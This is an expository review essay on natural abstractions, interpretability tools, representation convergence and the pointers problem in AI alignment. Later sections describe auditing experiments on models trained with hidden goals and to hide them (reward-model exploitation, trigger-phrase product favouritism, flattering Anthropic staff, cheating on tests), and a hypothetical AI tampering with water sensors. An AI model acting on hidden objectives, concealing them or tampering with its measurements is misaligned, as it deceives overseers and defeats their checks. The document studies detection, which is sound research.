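The choice of observer is a separate difficulty because two observers with the same parts and scale may differ in what they can compute. Suppose Alice's concept is a message and Bob's is the same message scrambled by a one-way permutation. Measures of information don't distinguish the two concepts, even though Alice can easily compute Bob's from hers and Bob cannot feasibly do the reverse.

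*Natural Abstractions* argues that this leaves a gap in the theory. When people claim that humans and AI systems will learn the same concepts, they mean that translating between them will be fairly easy, and that claim cannot be expressed in information theory alone. Wentworth fully agreed and said he had spent the previous month mainly on this problem.

We could instead count only the information that a particular observer can use. V-information does this by fixing V, the family of predictors available to the observer. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible value of Y, and its score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that occurred. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest score that any predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest score without seeing X. Then

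I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

The transmitter described earlier sends a one-bit message or its opposite, depending on a coin toss. Suppose an observer sees both the transmitted bit and the toss, but can only give each bit a weight, add the weighted bits and convert the total into a probability. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so the observer has 0 bits of usable information about the message, even though the mutual information between the two bits and the message is 1 bit. If a simple circuit compares the two bits and outputs whether they differ, the same observer can read the message from that output and has 1 bit of usable information.

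Processing has therefore increased the usable information. Ordinary information cannot increase this way because of the data-processing inequality, on which the Telephone Theorem depends. For a limited observer, a message could be useless at one layer and clear at the next, after a decoder has unscrambled it, so usable information need not converge to a limit. A theory of concepts for such observers would need a new argument for why anything stable survives.

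*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) starts from the same paradox, that deterministic processing cannot create information but seems to create something useful. It introduces epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computation can learn from data. Epiplexity excludes time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to such an observer. For example, a good pseudorandom generator might stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output has at most 128 bits of ordinary entropy, but to an observer with limited time and no access to the seed, it looks like a million coin tosses with no structure to learn.

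The paper also proposes practical ways to estimate epiplexity, and these estimates track how well models perform on later tasks. Its main application is choosing training data, so it does not yet define a shared concept. In a later review of *Natural Abstractions*, a reader similarly asked that, if the theory claims all minds learn the same abstractions, it should cover learning itself, including how much data and computation each abstraction requires.

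Wentworth relied on quantum uncertainty to get his short list of quantities that survive in the box of gas, but assuming a limited observer may also support that list. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* names chaotic systems as a source of time-bounded entropy. An observer with limited precision soon can't predict the motion of the molecules, even without quantum noise, while the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain predictable.

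This makes the summary depend on the observer, but only slightly. Suppose small errors in the molecules' positions grow tenfold with every collision. An observer whose measurements are a million times more precise can then predict only six more collisions, so very different observers agree on the summary after a short time. How much a concept depends on the observer's abilities is a property of the system. The dependence is much stronger for a scrambled message, where someone with the secret key can recover everything and everyone else can recover almost nothing.

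### What the observer wants

Observers may also want different things, but this matters only when a summary lacks room for everything relevant and they must choose what to keep. Suppose a weather report has room for one bit, and frost and rain are independent and equally likely. A fruit grower wants the bit used for frost, while a hiker wants it used for rain. With two bits, they would use the same report. Minds are far smaller than the world they describe, so they often lack room for everything relevant too.

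Wentworth answers that information relevant in many distant places is likely to be relevant to whatever an agent wants. He also argues that people can refer to a summary too large for them to hold in mind. For example, someone can talk about the DNA sequence that trees of one species share, and learn new facts about it, without knowing the sequence. Both answers are reasonable, but the first has a limit. It gives good reason to expect agents to agree on widely useful facts, such as whether a bridge is standing, and less reason to expect agreement on details that matter only to some of them.

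He further claims that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set, with few near-duplicates. People who disagree about what to keep would then at least be choosing from the same options. Discreteness would also explain how children learn a word from a few examples. *Natural Abstractions* objects that no theorem shows this. The mathematics defines all the redundant information together, without dividing it into separate concepts. For example, the rotation speed and the temperature of a gear are both redundant across its surface, and so is any weighted sum of the two.

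Plateaus or interventions might help to divide the information about the gear into speed and temperature. If the gear stops turning long before it cools, information about its speed and information about its temperature fade at different times, and a weighted sum of the two quantities would lose part of its content at each of those times. A heater also changes the temperature without changing the speed. These facts favour speed and temperature over their mixtures, but neither is a general proof.

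Agents can also change what is relevant. A national border may be barely visible on the ground, yet it affects trade on other continents because officials and merchants act on it. Wentworth accepts that a concept can become natural this way, and notes that the effect doesn't require agents. If one tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of its DNA would predict nothing elsewhere, but in a world full of related trees, much of the same sequence would help predict theirs. Relevance at a distance can therefore be a fact about the world and still depend on which agents are in it.

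The critic who raised the example of caustics doubts that even the gas provides observer-independent concepts. To define the gas's entropy, physicists must divide its possible states into cells, and different divisions give different values. This objection holds for entropy but not for energy, the number of molecules or volume, which don't depend on how the states are divided. Wentworth adds that aliens with a very different physics would either have an equivalent of energy conservation or make false predictions.

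The same critic's explanation for the similarities between today's AI systems is more damaging to universality. These systems learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for human eyes, and from text about subjects that interest people. Shared data and similar learning methods would lead to shared concepts even if nothing about the world made those concepts special.

Shared data may be enough to give AI systems concepts that people recognise. Humans and these systems deal with the same objects at the same scale, and systems that work for people must track many of the things people care about. But this reason for agreement holds only while the systems are trained on such data and for such work. A system trained only on simulations of quantum particles might have no concept of a chair, and more of the same data would not give it one.

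## Reading structures inside neural networks

To apply any of these theories to a neural network, researchers must first decide which of its internal numbers count as close together. They can measure distance in several ways, and their choice affects what information a good summary keeps.

### Distance inside a network

One measure of distance in a neural network is the number of layers. A language model divides its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Each layer's hidden states depend on the text only through the previous layer, so the layers form the kind of chain that the Telephone Theorem describes.

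But this chain may lose nothing. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a result about transformers, the design behind most language models. When the weights are random, as they are before training, and the numbers have unlimited precision, different texts almost surely produce different hidden states at every layer. Each layer then keeps enough information to identify the whole text. Rounding in real computers may destroy a little of this information, but the layers mainly change how easily later layers can use it.

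Distance can also be measured by position in the text. Greenspan and colleagues note that language models carry information about topic, speaker and tone over long stretches, while grammatical details change from word to word. This resembles the difference between slow and fast variables in physics. But a transformer can copy information from any earlier token to the current one in a single layer, so the tokens in between are not a Markov blanket.

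A kernel measures how similarly a network treats two inputs, whatever their positions. Mathematicians break a kernel down into modes, which are patterns across the inputs, each with a number called its eigenvalue. The neural tangent kernel describes how training on one input changes the output on another. For very wide networks of a suitable kind, trained in small steps to reduce squared error, the error in a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−λt), where t is the training time. At t = 10, a mode with λ = 1 has almost no error left, one with λ = 0.1 has 37% left, and one with λ = 0.01 has 90% left. Ranking the modes by eigenvalue therefore shows the order in which the network learns them.

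Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have a built-in scale. At high noise levels only the overall composition of an image is detectable, and textures and edges appear as the noise falls. Greenspan and colleagues consider this one of the clearest cases of something like renormalization in AI, but warn that the parallel with physics is incomplete.

### A ranking with a guarantee

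Greenspan and colleagues want a tool that takes a network's features, a scale, and a behaviour that researchers care about. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour, and a bound on how much the discarded details could change it. They call this last property separation of scales. The tool would typically guarantee that no change confined to the discarded details, even a rare and potentially catastrophic one, can alter the behaviour by more than a stated amount.

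Some of the ingredients exist. The theory of kernels is well developed for very wide networks, and trained networks often have gaps between large and small eigenvalues, or directions in which their hidden states barely vary. Both patterns suggest that a network ignores much of the detail available to it. But the guarantee is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues don't know which scale is the natural one, and suspect it may combine several of the measures above. They also lack a rule for the rescaling step, because the numbers in a network have no units. They expect rigorous guarantees to hold first in toy models under restricted conditions, and they see no fundamental reason why networks must have fixed points.

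The hardest part is probably getting from a ranking of directions in the hidden states to a guarantee that the low-ranked ones don't matter. As with rowhammer, a detail that is negligible on average can be decisive on a rare input. A tool that keeps the directions with the most variance would discard a direction that varies only on such inputs. Ranking by variance therefore can't provide the guarantee unless researchers also measure what happens when they perturb the hidden states along the discarded directions.

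Greenspan and colleagues propose this kind of test, and say they can reasonably hope only for probabilistic guarantees, which protect less well against a deliberate attack.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction already has working tools, which search for an alignment map and test it with interchange interventions. The difficulty is knowing what a successful test means. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers put no limits on the alignment map, they can fit any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

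1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that every input has its own hidden state, so whoever builds the map can give each hidden state any label. An interchange intervention combines part of one label with part of another, and the combination usually belongs to no real input. The builder can therefore assign that combination to an unused hidden state that makes the network produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then passes the test because the builder has put the algorithm into it.

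The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found maps by training. They compared rotations with flexible alignment maps built from reversible neural networks. In a small network trained to check whether two pairs match in the same way, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier layers, while the flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all three. A researcher who used only rotations might have concluded that the third layer no longer contained the algorithm's variables in a usable form.

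They then tried untrained networks with random weights. On the same task, the most flexible maps matched the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The results for language models were more extreme. In one task, a text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something away, so the model should predict "Juana" as the next word. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. With flexible maps, the accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Even after training, the two smallest models could not do the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes the network solves the task.

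The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer alignment map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end. This suggests that rotations measure something about the model, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize that intuition.

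A test with new names was more informative. The flexible map failed when the test texts used names that were not in its training texts. It had learned facts about particular names, which it could not apply to others.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds by separating implementation from explanation. If an alignment map gives reliable control over a network, the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, however strange the map is. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of shapes match in the same way. If the child has learned the general algorithm, we would expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. A map that works only for the original shapes gives no reason to expect this.

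On this view, the permitted maps should depend on the kind of network and on what researchers want to predict. The paper suggests that linear maps are partly justified because later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form. It also cites evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how models handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency. This reply is reasonable and resembles the earlier proposal to count only information a given observer can use. It also means that a high score on swaps does not by itself show that a network uses an algorithm.

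### False features from simple maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones helps less than researchers had hoped. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes between inputs and another that changes the output, and make them look like a single feature.

Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 after a masculine subject and +1 after a feminine one, and the network doesn't use it. The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive and singular if n is negative. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −1.

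An alignment map can describe this state by g and n − g instead of g and n. If we copy g from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man and leave n − g unchanged, n rises from −1 to +1 and the verb becomes plural. The subject's gender then seems to control the verb, although the network never uses gender. A rotation could not do this with these numbers, because it can raise n by at most half the change in g, which brings n only to 0. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce false features, but under stricter conditions.

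They found this false rule in Pythia-1B, a language model that handles both gender and number correctly. Each of their maps was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates, so it was only slightly more flexible than the usual maps.

The second case is more plausible than the claim that "a woman" takes a plural verb. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Researchers had proposed that Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, might have an internal variable for the carry. Earlier attempts to find it with rotations had failed, but Sutter and colleagues seemed to find it with slightly more flexible maps. Copying the supposed variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 could change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

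Further tests suggested that the carry variable was false. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For the real feature that makes verbs agree with singular or plural subjects, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the correct verbs. Deleting the two-dimensional space in which the map had found the carry lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%.

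The deletion test is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. These two dimensions also illustrate a problem for separation of scales. Deleting them does almost nothing, but pushing the hidden state far enough within them changes the answer by ten. A guarantee based only on deletions would not account for this effect, so researchers must also state how large a push the guarantee covers.

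*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes an abstraction and its blocks of variables as given and studies which changes to a representation preserve that abstraction. This could help researchers transfer a trusted explanation from one representation to another. They would still need to decide which explanation to trust. For that, deletions, tests on new inputs and the geometry of the hidden states all seem more useful than swaps alone.

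### Whether networks learn the same concepts

If good concepts are redundant, separately trained networks should tend to learn the same ones. Huh and colleagues proposed a well-known version of this idea in 2024, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the internal representations of networks converge towards a shared statistical model of reality as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

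It is not obvious how to test this. If two networks process the same text and neither loses any information about it, every fact about the text can be recovered from both, so redundancy in the information-theoretic sense is trivial. Researchers therefore compare how networks arrange their inputs. In the main experiments, one network processes an image and the other processes its caption.

One measure counts shared neighbours. For each captioned image, it finds the ten other images with the most similar hidden states, does the same for the caption, and counts how many image-caption pairs appear on both lists. Another, called centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' similarities across all pairs of inputs. The original work found that scores on both kinds of measure were higher for more capable language models.

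*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. With a fixed number of test inputs, CKA between unrelated hidden states rises as the hidden states get longer. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a lucky match is more likely. Measuring similarity by shared neighbours reduces the problem considerably. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours each, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, whatever the size of the model.

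To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, then repeated the comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only the amount by which an original score exceeded almost all the shuffled scores. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models.

The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, which compares the overall shapes of the two sets of hidden states, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

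These correlations measure a trend, not how much any two networks have in common. The correlation could be near 1 even if the overlap only rose steadily from 2% to 4%.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may also remove real agreement. Taking the best match over many layers raises the chance level by an amount that depends on each model's hidden states. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of individual models, without looking at how well the pairs matched. When they compared fixed middle or final layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

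The result for neighbours depends on scale. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 re-test by Koepke and others, in which the overlap collapsed as the number of test inputs grew. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the same measure depends on much finer differences in the larger set. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed almost stable for some types of model. This fits the idea that networks form similar coarse groups of inputs but differ in the fine distinctions within them.

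*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that the structure shared by two networks extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Its evidence comes from comparing the networks' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs using the shortest possible total length of links. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by the two trees join an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the comparison of local neighbourhoods.

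Even real similarity between networks need not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 after training but 0.864 with random weights. One likely reason is that untrained networks of similar design preserve the similarities already present in their inputs, whereas training makes each network emphasize different ones. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the early processing of the input and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning tended to fail.

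*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that concepts on related topics clustered together in three of the four models it tested, but synonyms with different wording did so in only one. If the networks had converged on meaning, synonyms should have clustered more readily than concepts that merely share a topic. The pattern fits better with networks learning which words tend to occur together in their training texts.

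Despite these doubts, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. Both statements are compatible with the re-tests. Capable networks seem to overlap more in which things they represent as similar, at least coarsely. But this overlap is much weaker than the redundancy condition for natural latents, which would require a concept to be recoverable from each network. The tests also don't show whether the shared structure accounts for everything else the networks have in common, as the mediation condition requires.

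### Dictionaries that depend on their size

Researchers who want a list of a network's concepts often use a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of only a few of them. They use it mainly because people can often interpret the dictionary's entries. If a network had one natural set of concepts, different dictionaries should recover the same set.

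The entries change with the size of the dictionary. Greenspan and colleagues describe an entry for "scientist" that splits into separate entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer when researchers enlarge the dictionary. They compare this to renormalization, where objects that look identical at a coarse scale become distinguishable at a finer one.

Splitting can also remove the general concept. Suppose a network represents Einstein as the sum of a "scientist" direction and an "Einstein" direction, and represents two other scientists in the same way. If the dictionary has only one entry, the best choice is close to "scientist". A dictionary with four entries could list all four directions, but it would need two entries to describe each person. A dictionary with three entries, one for each complete sum, would need only one. Training that rewards short descriptions therefore favours the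 three sums, and "scientist" disappears from the dictionary even if the network uses that direction.

So the dictionary can lack an entry for a concept the network has, or contain one for a concept the network doesn't treat as a unit. Researchers designed the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder partly to deal with splitting. Greenspan and colleagues suggest matching the dictionary's resolution to the finest structure the network has learned, but there is no established way to measure that structure. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a sparse autoencoder could merge a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs, as their alignment maps did.

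### DNA and dormant goals

All the accounts so far focus on information that has effects elsewhere. But some important structures inside a system have little effect outside it, at least for now. For example, most of a tree's DNA sequence has no visible effect a few metres away, so a summary of one cell for a distant observer would leave out most of the sequence.

The tree's DNA sequence is still relevant far away because it has so many copies. Nearly every living cell in the tree contains it, and related trees share much of it. If we discarded the DNA of one cell, we could restore it from another, so resampling would preserve the sequence even though it is hidden inside each cell.

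A dormant goal in an AI model may not have this protection. Suppose someone has trained a model to favour one company's products, but only after a certain phrase appears, which happens in one conversation in a million. The other conversations contain no sign of the goal, so it can't be a natural latent over separate conversations. A causal abstraction has to include the goal only if the allowed interventions include typing the phrase. If we rank features by how much they vary, the goal comes near the bottom.

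The model may have thousands of copies on different servers, and the goal is perfectly redundant across them. But every other detail of the weights is too, so this redundancy doesn't help anyone find the goal. DNA has the same problem, because cells also copy the stretches that do nothing. Biologists identify the important stretches partly by comparing species, since evolution tends to preserve them. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare separately trained models. That might reveal a goal that training often produces, but it would discard a goal peculiar to a single model.

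### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers have planted such goals in models to test whether people can find them. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and others at Anthropic, one team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then had to find it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams could test the model's behaviour, use tools to read its internal states and, in all but one case, search its training data. Only the team without access to the training data failed.

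Redundancy helps explain this result. The model had learned to conceal its objective, but the training data contained many separate traces of it, so the successful teams did not have to rely on the model alone. However, one model and four teams can't establish which tools work in general.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for repeated tests. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and opposition to specific laws on AI. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

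The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the target. In most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate across all targets |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
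| Generated prompts for plain text completion | 58.0% |
| Generated prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Generated openings that the target must continue | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts, runs the target on them and gives the investigator the results, without reading the target's internal states. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was no better than with chat alone, partly because it often failed to use the techniques.

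Tools that read or changed internal states helped with some target models. For models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models that learned from demonstrations and received the same training against confession. When that training was stronger, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

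Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but made a large difference for one model, which opposed laws on AI. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, after noticing features related to AI governance and criticism of government and asking about them. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about internal states in ordinary language, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

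Even when a tool found relevant information inside the network, the investigator couldn't always use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers to fit the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features in it about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better with the same tools.

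The clearest example of a hidden trace was a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour through chat alone, and none of the tools for reading the model's internal states helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies, which revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one version of the model and 14 of 16 for another. Most of the model's answers didn't show the behaviour, but training had left a second trace in the kinds of users the model wrote.

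Such traces depend heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% for models that learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that narrow training of this kind may be unusually easy to detect. They cite work by Minder and others, who compared a model's internal states before and after such training and could often identify what the training was about. That method looks for differences between two nearly identical models, which is the reverse of a search for redundancy. It suits a dormant goal well if investigators have an earlier version of the model without the goal. If a goal developed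 gradually throughout training, there might be no such version, and the goal's effects on the internal states might be more spread out.

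## Stating goals in concepts that hold at a distance

Someone who found an unwanted goal inside an AI system would still have to give the system a better one. Suppose a woman tells an AI to keep her friend happy. Her instruction refers to something in her own model of the world, and the AI has to find the matching thing in its model, which may look different. Wentworth described this problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

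### Values that depend on hidden variables

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner who has a causal model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected u(X). X is the collection of variables in the model, and u measures how good the person considers each state of affairs. Most of the variables are latent, so the person has to infer them from sights and sounds, which often leave their values uncertain. For example, a smiling friend may be in pain. The person cares about how the friend actually feels, so u depends on facts that the person may never learn.

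Some latent variables in a person's model may not correspond to anything real. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts, but if ghosts don't exist, the AI can't make them happy. More generally, an AI that reasons with the person's model shares its mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that the person's values are about.

Watching what people choose doesn't solve the problem. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) represents a person's values as a function that assigns a value to each outcome the person cares about, and treats recovering this function from behaviour as an underdetermined problem. In Wentworth's version, the difficulty arises even for people who never make mistakes. Suppose one person values h₁, a friend's happiness, and another values h₁ + h₂, where h₂ is the happiness of a stranger whom neither can affect. They make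 identical choices, so an AI couldn't tell from those choices which of them it was serving, and the difference matters if the AI can affect the stranger.

Asking people also has problems. An AI might show them pictures of possible worlds and ask for a ranking. They would rank a world low if they saw mass graves in its news reports, but they would miss a genocide that the pictures left out. The AI could conclude that people object only to genocides that are reported in the news. It could instead ask them to rank its possible actions, but then they would have to foresee the consequences. Some actions might not even fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval person's.

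Many latent variables do match something in the world, which is a reason for hope. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and an alien who examined one tree would learn about others. Suppose a friend's happiness is a natural latent over parts of the world that the woman and the AI both model. Then, by the translation theorem, any AI that meets the theorem's assumptions has a latent from which hers can be computed, whatever else its model contains.

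### The theorem's assumptions, for a person and an AI

The theorem assumes that the woman and the AI assign the same probabilities to two parts of the world, such as her friend's face and voice. An AI that predicts better than she does violates this assumption. But the proof still works if, under the AI's probabilities, the AI's latent explains the dependence between face and voice, and face and voice each reveal the friend's happiness.

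So the AI can know more than the woman without losing her concept of happiness. For example, it might discover that colds affect both face and voice, whereas she thought paleness and hoarseness were unrelated. Happiness then no longer explains all the dependence between face and voice, but each still reveals it, so the AI's larger latent still determines it.

The translation gets worse when the AI knows of cases where the signs disagree. Suppose happiness and unhappiness are equally common, and the woman believes that face and voice always agree. If the AI knows that they disagree 5% of the time, each leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about what the other shows. The AI's latent may then leave up to 0.29 bits of uncertainty about happiness as the face shows it, by the inequality for approximate latents. The theorem doesn't determine whether the woman meant what the face shows, what the voice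 shows, or something behind both.

The guarantee can also hold trivially. If the AI has read the friend's diary and already knows how she feels, her happiness is a constant under the AI's current probabilities. Even a latent that carries no information determines a constant, so the theorem holds without identifying anything in the AI that the woman could point to.

The second assumption is that both agents use the same division into parts. Wentworth and Lorell simply suppose that the two can agree or converge on one. This is plausible for a person and a robot looking at the same face, but less plausible for a language model whose observations are pieces of text.

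There is also a deeper conflict between redundancy and the pointers problem. Redundancy requires each part to reveal the latent, but the pointers problem arises largely because observations don't reveal the things people value. If the friend hides her pain well, neither her face nor her voice reveals it, so neither can serve as a part. Two regions of the friend's brain might each reveal it, but the woman has no detailed predictions about brain regions for the AI to agree with.

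The last assumption is that the AI's latent explains all the dependence between the parts. A trained network's internal numbers aren't labeled as its latent, so an investigator has to choose which ones to count. If the network has a complete record of the face, that record would qualify, because a complete copy of one part always explains its dependence on the others. But then the theorem establishes only that happiness can be computed from a complete record of the face, which was already assumed.

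A useful translation needs a small mediator. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems to represent natural latents when they have to pass predictions through a narrow channel, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that can carry those predictions. A transformer that can attend to all its earlier input has less need for one.

A method for matching concepts should at least report when a concept, such as ghosts, has no translation. Wentworth told a reader that he thinks a general method is probably possible if it is allowed to report such failures. The reader had suggested that the AI should learn how people would want it to handle them, since people have long experience of discovering that something they valued was never real.

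### Ten sensors and an AI that controls them

All of this concerns prediction, but an AI that pursues a goal also acts on the parts, and its actions can change the probabilities that made the concept natural.

Suppose ten sensors each report whether a reservoir is clean. The water is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and each sensor is independently wrong 1% of the time. Any one reading leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the state of the water, and the readings are independent of each other once that state is known. The state of the water is therefore a good natural latent over the readings.

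Suppose people tell an AI to keep the water clean, and it discovers that it can make every sensor read "yes" whether or not the water is clean.

| Share of days on which the AI pins the sensors | Uncertainty each sensor leaves about the water (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

If the AI always pins the sensors, their readings carry no information about whether the water is clean, so cleanliness is no longer redundantly encoded in them. The only natural latent over the pinned readings is an empty one. But an AI that still used the original probabilities would take ten "yes" readings to mean odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 that the water is clean, when the true odds are still even.

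Testing may not reveal the danger, as the second row of the table shows. Tampering on one day in a hundred barely changes the average, just as a rare rowhammer program barely changes a memory chip's average behaviour. But an AI that benefits from tampering has a reason to make it common.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimizes it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post, uses the law to argue that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. Even a perfect model of how people judge options would not help, because an AI that searches for the option people would rate highest may find one that only looks good.

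Wide redundancy provides some protection. Clean water also affects the fish, the plants on the bank and the health of everyone downstream. Cleaning the reservoir might be easier for an AI than faking all these traces, so a concept that is relevant in thousands of places is a safer target than ten readings. How much safer depends on how hard each trace is to fake, which will probably get easier as AI systems become more capable.

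### What a causal definition costs

A causal definition handles the pinned sensors better. Pinning a sensor intervenes on its reading without changing the water. If the goal refers to the water and the AI's causal model has the right arrows, pinning the sensors doesn't advance the goal.

The two approaches can also be combined. As with the two seismometers, agreement between the sensors is a reason to look for a common cause. Once someone has found that cause, the goal can refer to it directly, and it no longer matters if the sensors later disagree.

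This requires a causal model that includes the right variable, and several candidates may lie along the same path. The readings depend on voltages, which depend on the water around each probe, and that water normally resembles the rest of the reservoir, so all these variables usually agree. To distinguish the water around the probes from the rest of the reservoir, someone has to consider an intervention such as fitting a small filter around each probe, which cleans a litre of water and leaves the reservoir dirty. A capable AI may discover interventions that separate variables nobody had thought to distinguish.

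There may also be many ways to set the chosen variable, with different side effects. An AI could make the reservoir "clean" with a harmless filter or with a chemical that kills the fish. Total cholesterol had the same flaw. A model based on it could be nearly right on average but badly wrong for a few diets. An optimizer chooses which diet to use, so the average error is a poor predictor of the error it will cause.

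People can't or shouldn't carry out some of the interventions that would define a concept. Engineers can contaminate a tank of water to see which sensors respond, but nobody should cause severe suffering to check which variable represents it. For such concepts, people have to rely on observation, or on a causal model they can only partly test.

### Whether human values are natural concepts

Even a good method of pointing needs something in the AI to point at. Wentworth argued for optimism about this in *Alignment By Default*, a few months before he described the pointers problem. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where to find them. Neural networks, however, often represent a tree with a single neuron or a simple direction. He thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, and that human values might have a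 simple representation for the same reason.

One objection is that evolution assembled human values haphazardly, but Wentworth answers that evolution assembled trees haphazardly too. He adds that values are a property of humans, as a branching pattern is a property of trees, so the concept "human" should include information about them. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

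In a later comment, he said this estimate was about the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves. The distinction matters because an AI could have clear concepts of friendship, pain and freedom without a single concept for how people weigh them against each other.

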